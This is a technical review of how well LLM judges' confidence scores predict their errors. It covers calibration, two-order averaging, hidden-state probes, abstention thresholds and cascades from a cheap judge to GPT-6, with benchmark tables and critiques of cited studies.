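Jung and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions for chat assistants, and on the TL;DR summaries. The judges in their comparison are now two years out of date. Their two ablations kept the five prompts but changed the labels in the examples, using the annotators' majority preference in one and random labels in the other.

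| Confidence for GPT-4-turbo | AlpacaEval ECE | AlpacaEval AUROC | TL;DR ECE | TL;DR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Five prompts, random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Five prompts, majority labels | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
| Five prompts, individual annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

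The full method cut calibration error on AlpacaEval from 0.217 to 0.095, but examples with random labels cut it to 0.113, which is 85% of the improvement. So most of the gain didn't come from simulating people's preferences. It probably came from ensembling, since averaging over five prompts lowers confidence whenever their answers disagree, and GPT-4-turbo was already badly overconfident. The random-label run can't fully settle this, because it added the examples and the averaging at the same time, and even mislabelled examples show the judge what the task looks like.

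On TL;DR, the annotators' real preference labels improved ranking, raising the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.755. Random labels raised it only to 0.734.

Simulated Annotators improved the confidence estimates of weaker judges more. With label probability as the confidence measure, Mistral-7B had an AUROC of 0.457 on AlpacaEval, so its wrong verdicts tended to have slightly higher confidence than its right ones. Simulated Annotators raised the AUROC to 0.632, which is still poor.

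Badshah and colleagues compared Simulated Annotators with two-order averaging on Qwen2.5 judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Two-order averaging ranked errors better for both judges on all three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions for chat assistants with human votes on the answers, the 14B judge's AUROC was 0.600 with Simulated Annotators and 0.777 with two-order averaging. Two-order averaging also took two calls, compared with five for Simulated Annotators.

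This test puts Simulated Annotators at an unfair disadvantage. In the same experiments, plain label probability ranked errors better than Simulated Annotators in all six cases (0.704 on MT-Bench with the 14B judge), the reverse of what Jung and colleagues found. One difference is that Badshah and colleagues measured confidence as the winning label's share of five simulated votes, rather than as the average probability. With two labels, that share can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so a large share of the right and wrong verdicts must tie. Each tied pair adds only half a point to the AUROC, which moves it towards 0.5. The result is good evidence against counting five votes, but weaker evidence against averaging probabilities as Jung and colleagues did.

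Across four judges and three benchmarks, two-order averaging had a higher AUROC than label probability in all 12 cases, but the gains varied widely. They were 0.047 to 0.073 for the 14B judge and at most 0.027 for the 7B, 32B and 70B judges. For the 70B judge on Chatbot Arena, the gain was 0.001.

Li and colleagues offer a likely reason for the unevenness. They showed 1,850 preference pairs to a range of judges in both orders and recorded how confident each judge was when its verdict flipped. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 52% of its flips, and Qwen3.5-27B in 70%. Averaging the two orders raised Gemini's AUROC from 0.817 to 0.905 and Qwen's from 0.692 to 0.833. JEV had a confidence of at least 0.9 in only 3 of its 95 flips. Its unstable verdicts were already at the bottom of its confidence ranking, and averaging changed its AUROC from 0.863 to 0.858. So before paying for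 a second call on every item, a user can run a few hundred pairs in both orders and check whether the judge is confident when its verdicts flip.

Li and colleagues tested averaging with four candidates by showing JEV 100 sets of answers in four rotations each. Averaging the rotations raised the AUROC from 0.815 to 0.854, but it also raised the calibration error from 0.046 to 0.106 and lowered accuracy from 72% to 70%.

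### Stated confidence in older and newer judges

Judges' stated confidence used to be almost no help in finding their errors. In Badshah and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was between 0.450 and 0.502 for every judge on every benchmark, from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. Discarding the verdicts with low stated confidence would have worked about as well as discarding verdicts at random.

This did not show up in expected calibration error (ECE), which was lower for stated confidence than for two-order averaging in 7 of the 12 cases. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, Llama-3.1-70B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.059, which looks excellent, but an AUROC of 0.485, slightly worse than chance. A judge can get such a result by giving nearly the same confidence every time, as Judge A does.

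In September 2026, Li and colleagues reported very different results after asking GPT-6 for a verdict and a probability for every label. These stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.894 on RewardBench, 0.907 on JudgeBench (pairs of answers to hard questions that have an objectively right answer) and 0.831 on HaluEval, where the judge checks answers against supplied evidence. JEV's label probabilities, from single calls, reached 0.875, 0.745 and 0.827 on the same benchmarks. GPT-6, a general-purpose model that writes its probabilities as text, therefore roughly matched the specialised JEV on RewardBench and HaluEval and clearly beat it on JudgeBench.

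The improvement may not be due entirely to the newer model, because the two studies also differ in other ways. GPT-6 could reason before answering, and it gave a probability for each label instead of a single confidence score. Qwen3.5-27B had the same prompt as GPT-6 but ran without reasoning. Its AUROC of 0.692 on the preference pairs is far below GPT-6's but well above chance, so the prompt may account for part of the change. Small judges still seem to be bad at predicting their own errors. In Xu and colleagues' tests, which used a separate prompt for the confidence, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.572 and Qwen3-14B 0.595 on human judgments from MT-Bench.

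Hsiao tested whether better prompts can improve stated confidence, using up to 18 models. The judges gave a true-or-false verdict on a single text, with a confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao added to a standard prompt a warning that the judge had been consistently overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for "true", then for "false", and only then decide. The main test ran ten commercial models, split into an older and a newer group, on 2,700 items from AggreFact, a collection of tasks on whether a text is faithful to its source. Hsiao calls the groups "pre-2025" and "post-2025", but the older one includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in 2025.

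Together, the warning and the self-debate lowered calibration error by 4.5 percentage points in the older models and 3.1 in the newer ones. Nearly all of this reduction came from the warning. Self-debate alone barely improved calibration, although it spread the confidence values more widely. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on true and on false items) fell by 1.8 points in the older models and rose by 0.7 in the newer ones.

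Hsiao concludes that stated confidence is now a better choice than token probabilities for top commercial models, but the study's results support a narrower claim. Averaged over each group, calibration error with the standard prompt was 11.3% for the older models and 11.0% for the newer ones. With the full prompt it was 6.7% and 7.9%. The newer models were no better calibrated, and only handled the longer prompt better. The direct comparison with token probabilities covers four GPT models and three summarisation tasks, and it measures how well scores follow human ratings as the tasks become more subjective. None of these results measure how well confidence ranks judgments by their chance of being wrong, which is what a threshold needs. Still, stated confidence is the obvious option where a provider returns no token probabilities, and a one-line warning is easy to try.

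### What hidden states add

Radharapu and colleagues trained their probes on verdicts from PPE, a dataset with one part for human preferences and one for questions with checkable answers. They tested the probes on new PPE items and on two benchmarks not used in training. Here are the calibration errors for a judge based on Llama 70B, where "ten samples" is the share of ten sampled verdicts that agree with the majority.

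| Test set | Stated confidence | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |

The probe was much better calibrated than stated confidence on PPE and still did well on JudgeBench. On RewardBench it was worse calibrated than stated confidence, including for all six judges with a standard (dense) architecture. The worst case was a fine-tuned Llama 8B judge, whose probe had an expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.190, compared with 0.007 for its stated confidence.

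Radharapu and colleagues attribute this to caution. RewardBench is easier than the training data, so the judges are right more often than the probes predict, and overconfident judges happen to look well calibrated. They argue that a conservative probe is desirable in medicine or law, where accepting a wrong verdict can have serious consequences. They may be right, but the probe's calibration also failed to transfer, because it learned how often the judge was right on PPE and that rate didn't apply to RewardBench. On a workload harder than the training data, the probe could be overconfident instead.

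These calibration results don't show how well the probes rank errors, which Xu and colleagues did measure. On the MT-Bench judgments, their hidden-state score for an off-the-shelf Qwen3-8B judge had an AUROC of 0.710, compared with 0.636 for label probability. The gap was much larger on a proprietary auditing task with two verdicts, at 0.812 against 0.593. Treating the verdicts separately mattered on this task, where a single direction for all verdicts reached only 0.671.

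The advantage nearly disappears once the judge is trained for the task. After fine-tuning on labelled judgments, the 8B judge's label probability rose to 0.732 on MT-Bench, slightly above the hidden-state score of 0.726. The two were within 0.014 of each other in every fine-tuned setting that Xu and colleagues report. Fine-tuning apparently moves the information from the hidden state into the output, where it can be read without a probe. A probe is therefore most useful for a judge that has not been trained for the task, provided that enough of its verdicts are labelled to compute the direction.

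One of their results shows how AUROC can mislead. The untrained 14B judge gave almost every item in the auditing task the same verdict, yet its hidden-state score had an AUROC of 0.831. When a judge always answers "non-critical", detecting its errors is the same task as detecting the critical items. The hidden state contained fairly good information about which items were critical, but the judge's verdicts did not reflect it.

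### Errors made with high confidence

A user with a confidence threshold of 0.9 mostly cares about the errors above it. Li and colleagues measured the share of each judge's errors that had a confidence of at least 0.9, using single calls. On RewardBench, the share was 21% for JEV, 41% for GPT-6 and 53% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On JudgeBench, the shares were 12%, 25% and 68%, respectively. By this measure JEV, the cheap specialised judge, does best, and the threshold would miss most of Gemini's errors on JudgeBench.

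These shares can mislead because a judge that makes few errors can make a large share of them at high confidence and still be safer to trust. On JudgeBench, JEV was wrong on 6.5% of the verdicts it gave with a confidence of at least 0.9, and GPT-6 on only 2.0%. On RewardBench the order was reversed, with 2.1% for JEV and 3.5% for GPT-6. The error rate above the threshold is the accepted-set error, so it is the number to compare when choosing a judge. The share of errors above the threshold is the fraction of a judge's mistakes that escalation misses.

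Some of the confident errors counted against judges are mistakes in the labels. A member of Li and colleagues' team, who saw neither the labels nor the judges' outputs, rechecked the items on which JEV or GPT-6 was marked wrong in a sample of 240 HaluEval answers. With the corrected labels, JEV's errors fell from 30 to 10 and GPT-6's from 32 to 4. When a judge is confident and right but the label is wrong, its AUROC on the original labels is lower, so the HaluEval figures of about 0.83 may understate how well both judges rank their real errors.

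### When the wrong answer is more elaborate

Li and colleagues also tested whether a polished wrong answer can distort a judge's confidence as well as its verdict. They used 500 prompts from RM-Bench, which provides a right and a wrong answer to each, both written in three styles from plain to elaborate, so they could vary the style of an answer without changing its content.

JEV's two-order confidence separated correct verdicts from wrong ones less well when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. Its AUROC was 0.764 in that case, compared with 0.839 when both answers had the same style. JEV's accuracy also fell, from 85.4% with matched styles to 76.6%. Among verdicts with a confidence from 0.9 up to 0.95, JEV was wrong on 26 of 151 (17%) when the wrong answer was more elaborate, compared with 7 of 136 (5%) when the styles matched.

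This failure is more serious than difficulty with a question. Difficulty tends to push the label probability towards 0.5, where a threshold catches it, but an elaborate style seems to push it towards the wrong answer, making the judge more confident as it goes wrong. Accepting only verdicts at 0.99 or above would still have kept errors low, at 5 in 354 accepted verdicts, but would have required escalating about three quarters of the pairs.

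GPT-6's verdicts were much less sensitive to style. Its accuracy fell from 91.8% to 90.1%.

The effect matters most when the models under evaluation have learned to write impressively, for instance through training against a judge that gives higher scores to long, well-formatted answers. If a team set its confidence threshold using plain answers, that threshold may let through three times as many errors on these models' answers at the same confidence.

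### Temperature scaling

If a judge's confidence is too high or too low across the board, the standard repair is temperature scaling. It adjusts all the probabilities with one number, T. For a verdict between two labels with confidence q, the new confidence is

q′ = q^(1/T) / (q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T))

In temperature scaling, a temperature T above 1 moves the judge's confidence towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves it towards 1. The user picks the T that makes the labels in a small calibration set most probable.

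Li and colleagues fitted the temperature T for JEV separately on three tasks and got 0.65 for RewardBench, 2.15 for JudgeBench and 4.45 for HaluEval. These values change a confidence of 0.95 to 0.99, 0.80 and 0.66 respectively. According to these fits, JEV was underconfident on RewardBench and overconfident on the other two, so no single correction works for all three tasks.

They then checked the fits on held-out items using negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(probability of the correct label), which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so lower values are better. Scaling lowered it on HaluEval from 0.496 to 0.304, but raised it on JudgeBench (0.449 to 0.475) and RewardBench (0.192 to 0.216).

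The likely cause is the small fitting sets, with 64 pairs for RewardBench and 32 for JudgeBench, because a few errors can change T a lot. Even the HaluEval improvement may be partly an artefact, since softening the probabilities also reduces the penalty for disagreeing with a wrong label.

With two labels, temperature scaling doesn't change how verdicts rank by confidence, so it makes no difference to a user who sets a threshold on labelled data, though it does matter to one who applies Chow's rule.

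### What a benchmark can't show about a new workload

An AUROC describes one judge, with one prompt, on one mix of items, and it can be imprecise when the judge makes few errors. GPT-6 made 24 errors on JudgeBench's 350 pairs. Its AUROC of 0.907 has a standard error of about 0.04 by a common approximation, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.98.

A judge's AUROC also depends on the mix of test items. JEV's is 0.875 on RewardBench and 0.745 on JudgeBench, and a company's own workload may resemble either or neither. A judge whose confidence mainly separates easy subjects from hard ones will score higher on a broad benchmark than on a workload of only logic puzzles, where telling subjects apart doesn't help.

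The error rate among accepted verdicts may change from one workload to another even if the ranking carries over perfectly. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of a judge's right verdicts and 20% of its wrong ones. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the error rate among accepted verdicts is 0.02 / 0.74, or 2.7%. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, the same threshold gives 0.08 / 0.56, or 14.3%.

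A change in workload can also affect how a judge behaves. *BabelJudge* (2026) tested a Qwen2.5-7B judge in several languages and swapped the order of the answers. In Swahili, order consistency fell to 0.480, meaning that the swap changed the verdict about half the time. Padded answers also fooled the judge more easily in Hindi than in English. Benchmarks in English alone would not have revealed either problem.

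Small changes to the question can also change a judge's answers. JEV changed four verdicts when Li and colleagues reworded the instructions for 48 items, and none when they repeated the original request. Switching between a two-label choice and a yes-or-no question changed its probabilities by 0.055 on average. That is enough to move many items across a threshold, so a threshold applies only to the exact prompt and output format it was set for.

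A judge's errors are hardest to anticipate when it lacks the information it needs to decide. On general answers with no reference text to check against, JEV's AUROC was 0.498, about the same as chance. Demir cites a separate evaluation in which JEV's confidence sometimes stayed high even when the input contained no relevant information. Demir's experiment used legal questions with several candidate answers and a "none of these" option. When the right answer was missing, ordinary language models picked a wrong one 38% to 86% of the time. JEV did so 30% of the time, but it also chose "none" on 26% of the questions where the right answer was present. Most judging benchmarks include a right answer for every item, so they can't be used to measure this failure.

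The only real way to check a confidence signal on a new workload is to label some items from that workload, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If a judge is right 90% of the time, 100 labeled items contain about ten errors. With a true AUROC of 0.85, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.08. A sample of that size can show that a signal is useless on the new workload, but it is far too small to show whether two-order averaging beats label probability there.

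## Replays of selective judging on stored human labels

Most published figures on selective judging come from replays. Researchers take a dataset that people have already labelled, run the judge on every item and store its verdicts and confidence scores. They then randomly split the items into a calibration set, on which they choose the confidence threshold, and a test set, on which they measure coverage and accepted-set error against the stored labels. Repeating the split takes almost no compute because the verdicts are already stored, so researchers usually do it 100 or 1,000 times.

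A replay collects no new human answers, and items below the threshold are left out of the count. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues write that their system flags such items for human review, but they add in a footnote that they did not implement the review. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) uses only public datasets with existing preference labels. In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026), sending a pair to a person after the judge abstains is optional.

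When a fixed pool of labels is divided into calibration and test sets, a threshold whose error rate is lower in the calibration set than in the whole pool by luck will have a higher rate in the test set. Suppose a threshold accepts 1,000 items in the whole pool, 100 of them wrong, and each half gets 500 of the accepted items. If 45 of the errors land in the calibration set, its error rate is 9%, and the other 55 give the test set a rate of 11%.

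*Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a tutorial for the Python library MAPIE, has working code for a single split of the data. Its judge abstains on 7.7% of the test items, but the code generates the judge's scores randomly, making them higher for hallucinated answers, so the figure isn't evidence about any real judge.

### Thresholds with and without a margin

Jung and colleagues split each of three datasets 1,000 times, with δ set to 0.1. They used 500 calibration items for the TL;DR summaries and for Chatbot Arena, and 392 for Auto-J, a smaller benchmark of chat answers. Their cascade went from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo. Each cell of the table below gives coverage first, then the share of splits in which the accepted verdicts met the target on the test set.

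| Rule | TL;DR, 90% agreement | Chatbot Arena, 85% | Auto-J, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, accept everything | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% / 42.0% | 95.2% / 0.1% | 72.0% / 2.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo, lowest threshold that met the target on the calibration set | 57.7% / 47.5% | 60.9% / 54.4% | 42.9% / 56.5% |
| Cascade with the binomial bound | 55.7% / 90.8% | 63.2% / 91.0% | 42.6% / 90.2% |

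The third rule uses labels but does not allow for chance, and it failed in about half the runs on every dataset. Using cheaper judges made little difference. With GPT-3.5-turbo alone, the rule succeeded in 57.2% of runs on Chatbot Arena and 52.1% on Auto-J. It succeeded in 79.0% on TL;DR, but accepted only 9.4% of the pairs there.

The second rule assumes the judge's confidence is accurate, so it needs no labels. It almost never worked on Chatbot Arena and Auto-J. Its 42% success rate on TL;DR is puzzling, because elsewhere in the paper GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority on at most 78.8% of TL;DR pairs. Even if every rejected verdict was wrong, the accepted 89.6% could have agreed with humans at most 88% of the time, below the target. One of these numbers is probably wrong, unless they come from different subsets of the data.

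Between the last two rows, the binomial bound raised the success rate from about a half to 90%, while coverage fell two points on TL;DR and rose two points on Chatbot Arena. But the last row also adds two judges, which can accept items that GPT-4-turbo would have rejected, so the comparison doesn't isolate the bound's effect on coverage.

Users may also get less coverage than the reported 63%. On Chatbot Arena, the cascade's accepted verdicts agreed with humans 85.8% of the time on average, less than one point above the target. At 63% coverage, a calibration set of 500 labels would contain about 316 accepted items. Even a single judge passes the binomial test at that size only if about 12% or fewer are wrong, so average agreement should have been closer to 88%. Chance alone moves the error rate among 316 items by about two points, so with average agreement of 85.8%, the failure rate should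 also have been far above 9%. Jung and colleagues don't discuss either discrepancy. If their thresholds were looser than the stated rule allows, 63% overstates the coverage users would get from 500 labels.

### SCOPE at a 10% target

In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues replayed 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks. They report average error over the splits, which fits SCOPE's weaker guarantee, but no success rates, so their results can't be compared directly with those of Jung and colleagues.

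In each cell below, the first number is the judge's error rate if it decides every pair (using both answer orders), and the second is SCOPE's coverage at a 10% target.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.2% / 24.6% | 19.3% / 59.4% | 23.4% / 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.4% / 50.4% | 12.6% / 89.2% | 21.0% / 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.6% / 50.2% | 10.6% / 98.3% | 20.8% / 55.1% |
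| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% / 54.3% | 12.0% / 93.5% | 19.0% / 58.3% |

Coverage depends heavily on how far the judge's error rate is from the target before it abstains. The 32B judge kept 98.3% of the pairs on RewardBench because it was wrong on only 10.6% without abstaining, so it had to drop very few to get below 10%. On MT-Bench, where the judges' errors have to fall by more than half, no judge kept much more than half of the pairs.

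Badshah and colleagues compared SCOPE with two simpler thresholds. Accepting every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9 gave coverage of 81% to 97%, but its error exceeded the 10% target in 11 of the 12 cases and reached 25%. Choosing the threshold by its observed error on the calibration set, with no correction, came much closer to the target. Its error still averaged above 10% in all 12 cases, by 0.3 points or less in nine and by 1.4 to 2.4 points in the other three.

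The paper also reports that SCOPE accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as the uncorrected threshold. That figure comes from the 7B judge on MT-Bench, where SCOPE accepted 24.6% of verdicts and the uncorrected threshold accepted 10.2%. SCOPE's calibration rule can't explain the gain, because the imaginary error it adds can only lower coverage when the verdicts and confidence scores are the same. The gain must come from the confidence signal, since SCOPE used two-order averaging and the simpler thresholds used label probability from a single call.

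Two-order averaging raised the 7B judge's AUROC on MT-Bench only from 0.658 to 0.685, but it more than doubled coverage at a 10% target. AUROC can be a poor guide to coverage at a strict target, which depends only on the top of the confidence ranking.

### From coverage to human share

Papers report coverage, but a team planning its workload needs to know what share of cases humans will judge. That share is one minus coverage if people take every case the judge declines. The figures below convert SCOPE's coverage to the human share for two of the judges on MT-Bench.

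| Target error | 7B coverage | 7B human share | 70B coverage | 70B human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 98% | 7.2% | 93% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 75% | 54.3% | 46% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 44% | 79.0% | 21% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 20% | 95.0% | 5% |
| 25% | 99.1% | 1% | 100% | 0% |

At a 5% error target, or 95% agreement with human preferences, a team with 10,000 pairs of this kind would still have to read about 9,800 of them with the 7B judge and 9,300 with the 70B judge, so paying for a judge would save little work. At a 25% target, the team would have to read almost none, but only because the two judges' error rates without abstaining are already about that low. Abstention is useful for these judges at targets between roughly 10% and 20%.

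All of these judges date from 2024, and a stronger judge could well leave fewer pairs for people to judge. That reduction has a limit, because the target is agreement with human votes, and no judge can reliably predict a vote on a pair where voters are split.

The human share also excludes the labels used for calibration, which numbered 1,000 in SCOPE's replays. With the 7B judge at a 10% target, a team would have to process about 4,100 new pairs before the judge saved as many labels as calibration had used. At a 5% target, the team would have to process around 56,000.

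### Letting the judge search before it abstains

An uncertain judge may only be missing a fact, in which case looking it up is cheaper than asking a person. Badshah and colleagues measured how much lookup helps with their two-threshold system, which searches the web only when the judge is unsure when relying on memory. They used 2,000 questions from each of four sets, with 100 splits. The small Qwen3-8B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B supplied the answers. The table gives the human share at a 20% target when Qwen3-8B is the judge.

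| Question set | Qwen3-8B answers, memory only | Qwen3-8B answers, with search | Llama-3.1-70B answers, memory only | Llama-3.1-70B answers, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 41% | 0% | 18% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | 93% | 18% | 78% | 53% |
| PopQA | 97% | 0% | 92% | 52% |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 26% | 73% | 53% |

Search reduced the human share in every row, often by a lot, but much of the reduction came from the judge getting better at the task rather than from the thresholds. From memory, Qwen3-8B was right about only 44% of its own PopQA answers, worse than a coin flip, compared with 88% when it had search results. A judge that searched for every PopQA question would be wrong 12% of the time, which meets the 20% target without thresholds. Always searching would also meet the target on TriviaQA.

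In those cases, the first threshold reduces the number of searches. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B's answers, the stronger Qwen3-14B judge settled 45% of the questions from memory, compared with 9% for Qwen3-4B. The second threshold matters on HotpotQA, where searching every time would leave 24% of the verdicts wrong. It also catches cases where searching makes the judge less certain, which happened on 14% to 29% of the items.

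The human shares in the table come from the uncorrected thresholds. With the correction that the proof requires, the shares for Qwen3-8B's own answers rise to 95% on Natural Questions and 70% on HotpotQA. Web search helped little with strict targets. At a 5% target, even with uncorrected thresholds, the same judge accepted 12% of the TriviaQA items and almost none on the other three sets.

Coverage also falls with fewer calibration labels. On HotpotQA at the 20% target, coverage was 55% with 200 labels, 70% with 500, 74% with 1,000 and 77% with 1,500, so the first few hundred labels provided most of it. On the easier TriviaQA, 200 labels were enough for 96% coverage.

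Coverage also depends on how the stored labels were produced. Badshah and colleagues, whose main results use a small language model's labels, repeated the replay with labels based on exact matches with the reference and with labels based on shared words. With Qwen3-14B as the judge on Natural Questions and a 15% target, coverage was 56% with the model's labels and 0% with either string-matching method. String matching marks a correct answer as wrong if its wording differs from the reference, so the replay counts the judge's correct verdict as an error. The judge and its confidence scores were the same in all three replays, so noisy labels could lead a user to reject a usable judge.

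### Answers from models missing from the calibration set

A team evaluating a new model usually has human labels only for older ones. Jung and colleagues simulated this by calibrating on one group of Chatbot Arena models and testing on another. Their full results follow.

| Target agreement | Average agreement | Coverage | Human share | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
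| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 9% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 28% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 45% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 68% | 90.7% |

At the 80% and 85% targets, testing on unfamiliar models raised the human share by seven or eight points compared with calibrating and testing on the same models. The average agreement is again surprisingly close to the target for a method that should leave a margin, and the same caution applies.

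The division was random, so both groups probably had weak and strong models. In practice, the new model is often better than all the models in the calibration set, and its mistakes may be harder to spot. The web-search experiment gives some idea of how much this could matter. After searching, the Qwen3-8B judge correctly judged 76% of Qwen3-8B's answers on HotpotQA but only 69% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Coverage at the 20% target was 74% for Qwen3-8B's answers and 47% for Llama-3.1-70B's. Badshah and colleagues kept the error under control by calibrating separately for each answering model. They don't report what happens when a threshold chosen on the weaker model's answers is applied to the stronger model's, as it would be for a team with a new model.

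### What happens outside the replay

Random splitting ensures that the calibration and test items resemble each other, as the guarantees assume. A 91% success rate over 1,000 splits is therefore a check on the method and its code, not a forecast for future workloads. More splits wouldn't change that, because they all reuse the same items. The division by model relaxes the assumption a little. Badshah and colleagues also relaxed it a little when they repeated their web searches three months later, using the same questions and answers, and coverage changed by at most six points.

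Replays also can't measure the work of the people who would judge the remaining items, because a stored label has no price or delay and is the same every time it is looked up. With the 7B judge on MT-Bench at a 10% target, people would decide 75% of the pairs. The overall error would be 2.4% if their verdicts always matched the stored labels, but 17.5%, mostly from the people, if they differed from the labels on one pair in five. That is still better than the judge's 26.2% alone, but well above the 10% target. The remaining items are also the ones that were hard for the judge, so reviewers may take longer over them and disagree more than they do on a random sample.

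Finally, most of these replays leave out ties. Badshah and colleagues removed every tied pair before sampling the 2,000 for SCOPE, so the reported shares of pairs left for people don't include those on which people had no preference. Jung and colleagues kept ties in one dataset, Auto-J. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human labels there only 63.2% of the time, which they suggest may be due to the ties, and a target of 80% agreement left 57% of the pairs for people. The same target left 21% on Chatbot Arena, which had no ties. Ties may explain only part of this gap, because the datasets also differ in other ways. But a user with new pairs can't remove the ties first, because finding them requires the human labeling that the judge is meant to reduce.

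## Tests of cascades from cheap judges to stronger ones

The replays above left items below the threshold out of the count. A cascade passes them to a stronger judge instead. Its value depends on how many items it passes on, how much it costs to judge them again, and how often the stronger judge corrects the cheap one's mistakes.

The two summaries of the landlord quarrel can show how a cascade works, using invented numbers. Mistral-7B, a small model, picks the clumsy summary with a confidence of 0.61. This is below its threshold of 0.85, so the cascade discards the verdict and puts the same question to GPT-3.5, without including Mistral's answer. GPT-3.5's confidence is 0.74, below its threshold of 0.80, so the question goes to GPT-4. GPT-4 picks the clumsy summary with a confidence of 0.91, and the cascade accepts this verdict because it is above the threshold of 0.78. The user pays for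 all three calls, whereas a pair that Mistral-7B settles needs only one cheap call. If GPT-4's confidence also falls below its threshold, the user pays for three calls and gets no verdict.

None of the tests in this section escalates to a human. The last model either abstains when it is unsure or gives a final verdict regardless.

### Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a chain

Jung and colleagues used this chain in their 2024 replays. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement, Mistral-7B gave 23.7% of the accepted verdicts, GPT-3.5 58.8% and GPT-4 17.5%. On the TL;DR summaries, with a 90% target, GPT-4 gave 43.5%.

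These shares understate how often the cascade used GPT-4, because the cascade abstains on a pair only after GPT-4's confidence has also proved too low. On Chatbot Arena, the cascade reached a judgment on 63.2% of the pairs. GPT-4 provided that judgment for about 11% of all pairs and also evaluated the 37% on which the cascade abstained, so it judged nearly half of all pairs. On TL;DR, it judged more than two thirds.

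The reported costs also exclude the cost of judging the pairs that a cascade leaves undecided. At an 80% target on Chatbot Arena, Jung and colleagues report that the API cost of their cascade with GPT-4 was 21.5% of the cost of running GPT-4 on every pair. A cascade of Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8×7B and GPT-3.5 cost 12.6%. The cascade with GPT-4 decided 77.6% of the pairs and the one without it decided 68.3%, which left the rest for someone else to decide.

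The reported cost of 0.215 can't include all of GPT-4's calls. GPT-4 must have judged the 22.4% of pairs that ended without a verdict, and at its normal price those calls alone would cost 0.224. Adding them would bring the total to about 0.44, a saving of about 56% rather than the 78.5% in the paper. Both totals also count only calls to OpenAI's models, so Mistral-7B and Mixtral are counted as free.

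Another cost comes from the confidence signal. Simulated Annotators runs each judge with several prompts, and the 0.215 is for a version with just one. At the 85% target, the five-prompt version that reached 63.2% coverage cost 2.85 times as much as a single GPT-4 pass over every pair. With one prompt, coverage was 60.9% and the cost was 0.655. The extra prompts therefore bought about two points of coverage for more than four times the money. (The 0.655 is large enough to include GPT-4's calls on the unsettled pairs, so the two cost figures may not count the same things.)

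### A judge that returns only probabilities

The best recent evidence comes from Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, who tested a cascade from JEV to GPT-6 in September 2026. JEV is a decision-only judge, meaning it returns a probability for each allowed label and writes no reasoning. Its seller, TypeSafe, charges only for input. On a common set of 120 items, JEV cost 4.4 cents per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 cost $12.18, 277 times as much. JEV's median response time was 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 at its low reasoning setting.

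The two judges were equally accurate on RewardBench, at 92.5%. On JudgeBench, JEV was right on 78.6% of the pairs and GPT-6 on 93.1%. The gap depended on the task. JEV stayed within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, refusals of harmful requests and whether supplied evidence supports an answer, all of which a model can judge by reading the text. It was 7 points behind on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. Within code, both judges scored 99% or more on RewardBench's code-repair pairs, where the bug is visible, but JEV was 21 points behind on LiveCodeBench problems, where the judge has to trace what the program does.

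JEV and GPT-6 are a promising starting point for a cascade, because GPT-6's reasoning can correct many of JEV's errors. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong.

### The held-out test

In this cascade, JEV's confidence is its average across the two orders of presenting the pair. If that average is below the threshold, GPT-6 judges the pair once, without seeing JEV's verdict, and GPT-6's verdict is final.

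Li and colleagues chose the threshold using 96 labelled pairs, 64 from RewardBench and 32 from JudgeBench. They ran both judges on these pairs and took the most permissive threshold that kept the cascade's accuracy within two points of GPT-6's. They fixed this rule and the candidate thresholds before seeing any results on the other pairs, so they couldn't adjust the threshold to improve those results. The rule gave a threshold of 0.9. These are the results on the 1,610 pairs not used to choose it.

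| Held-out pairs | Escalated | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Fee, as share of GPT-6's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 24.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 64.8% | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 67% |
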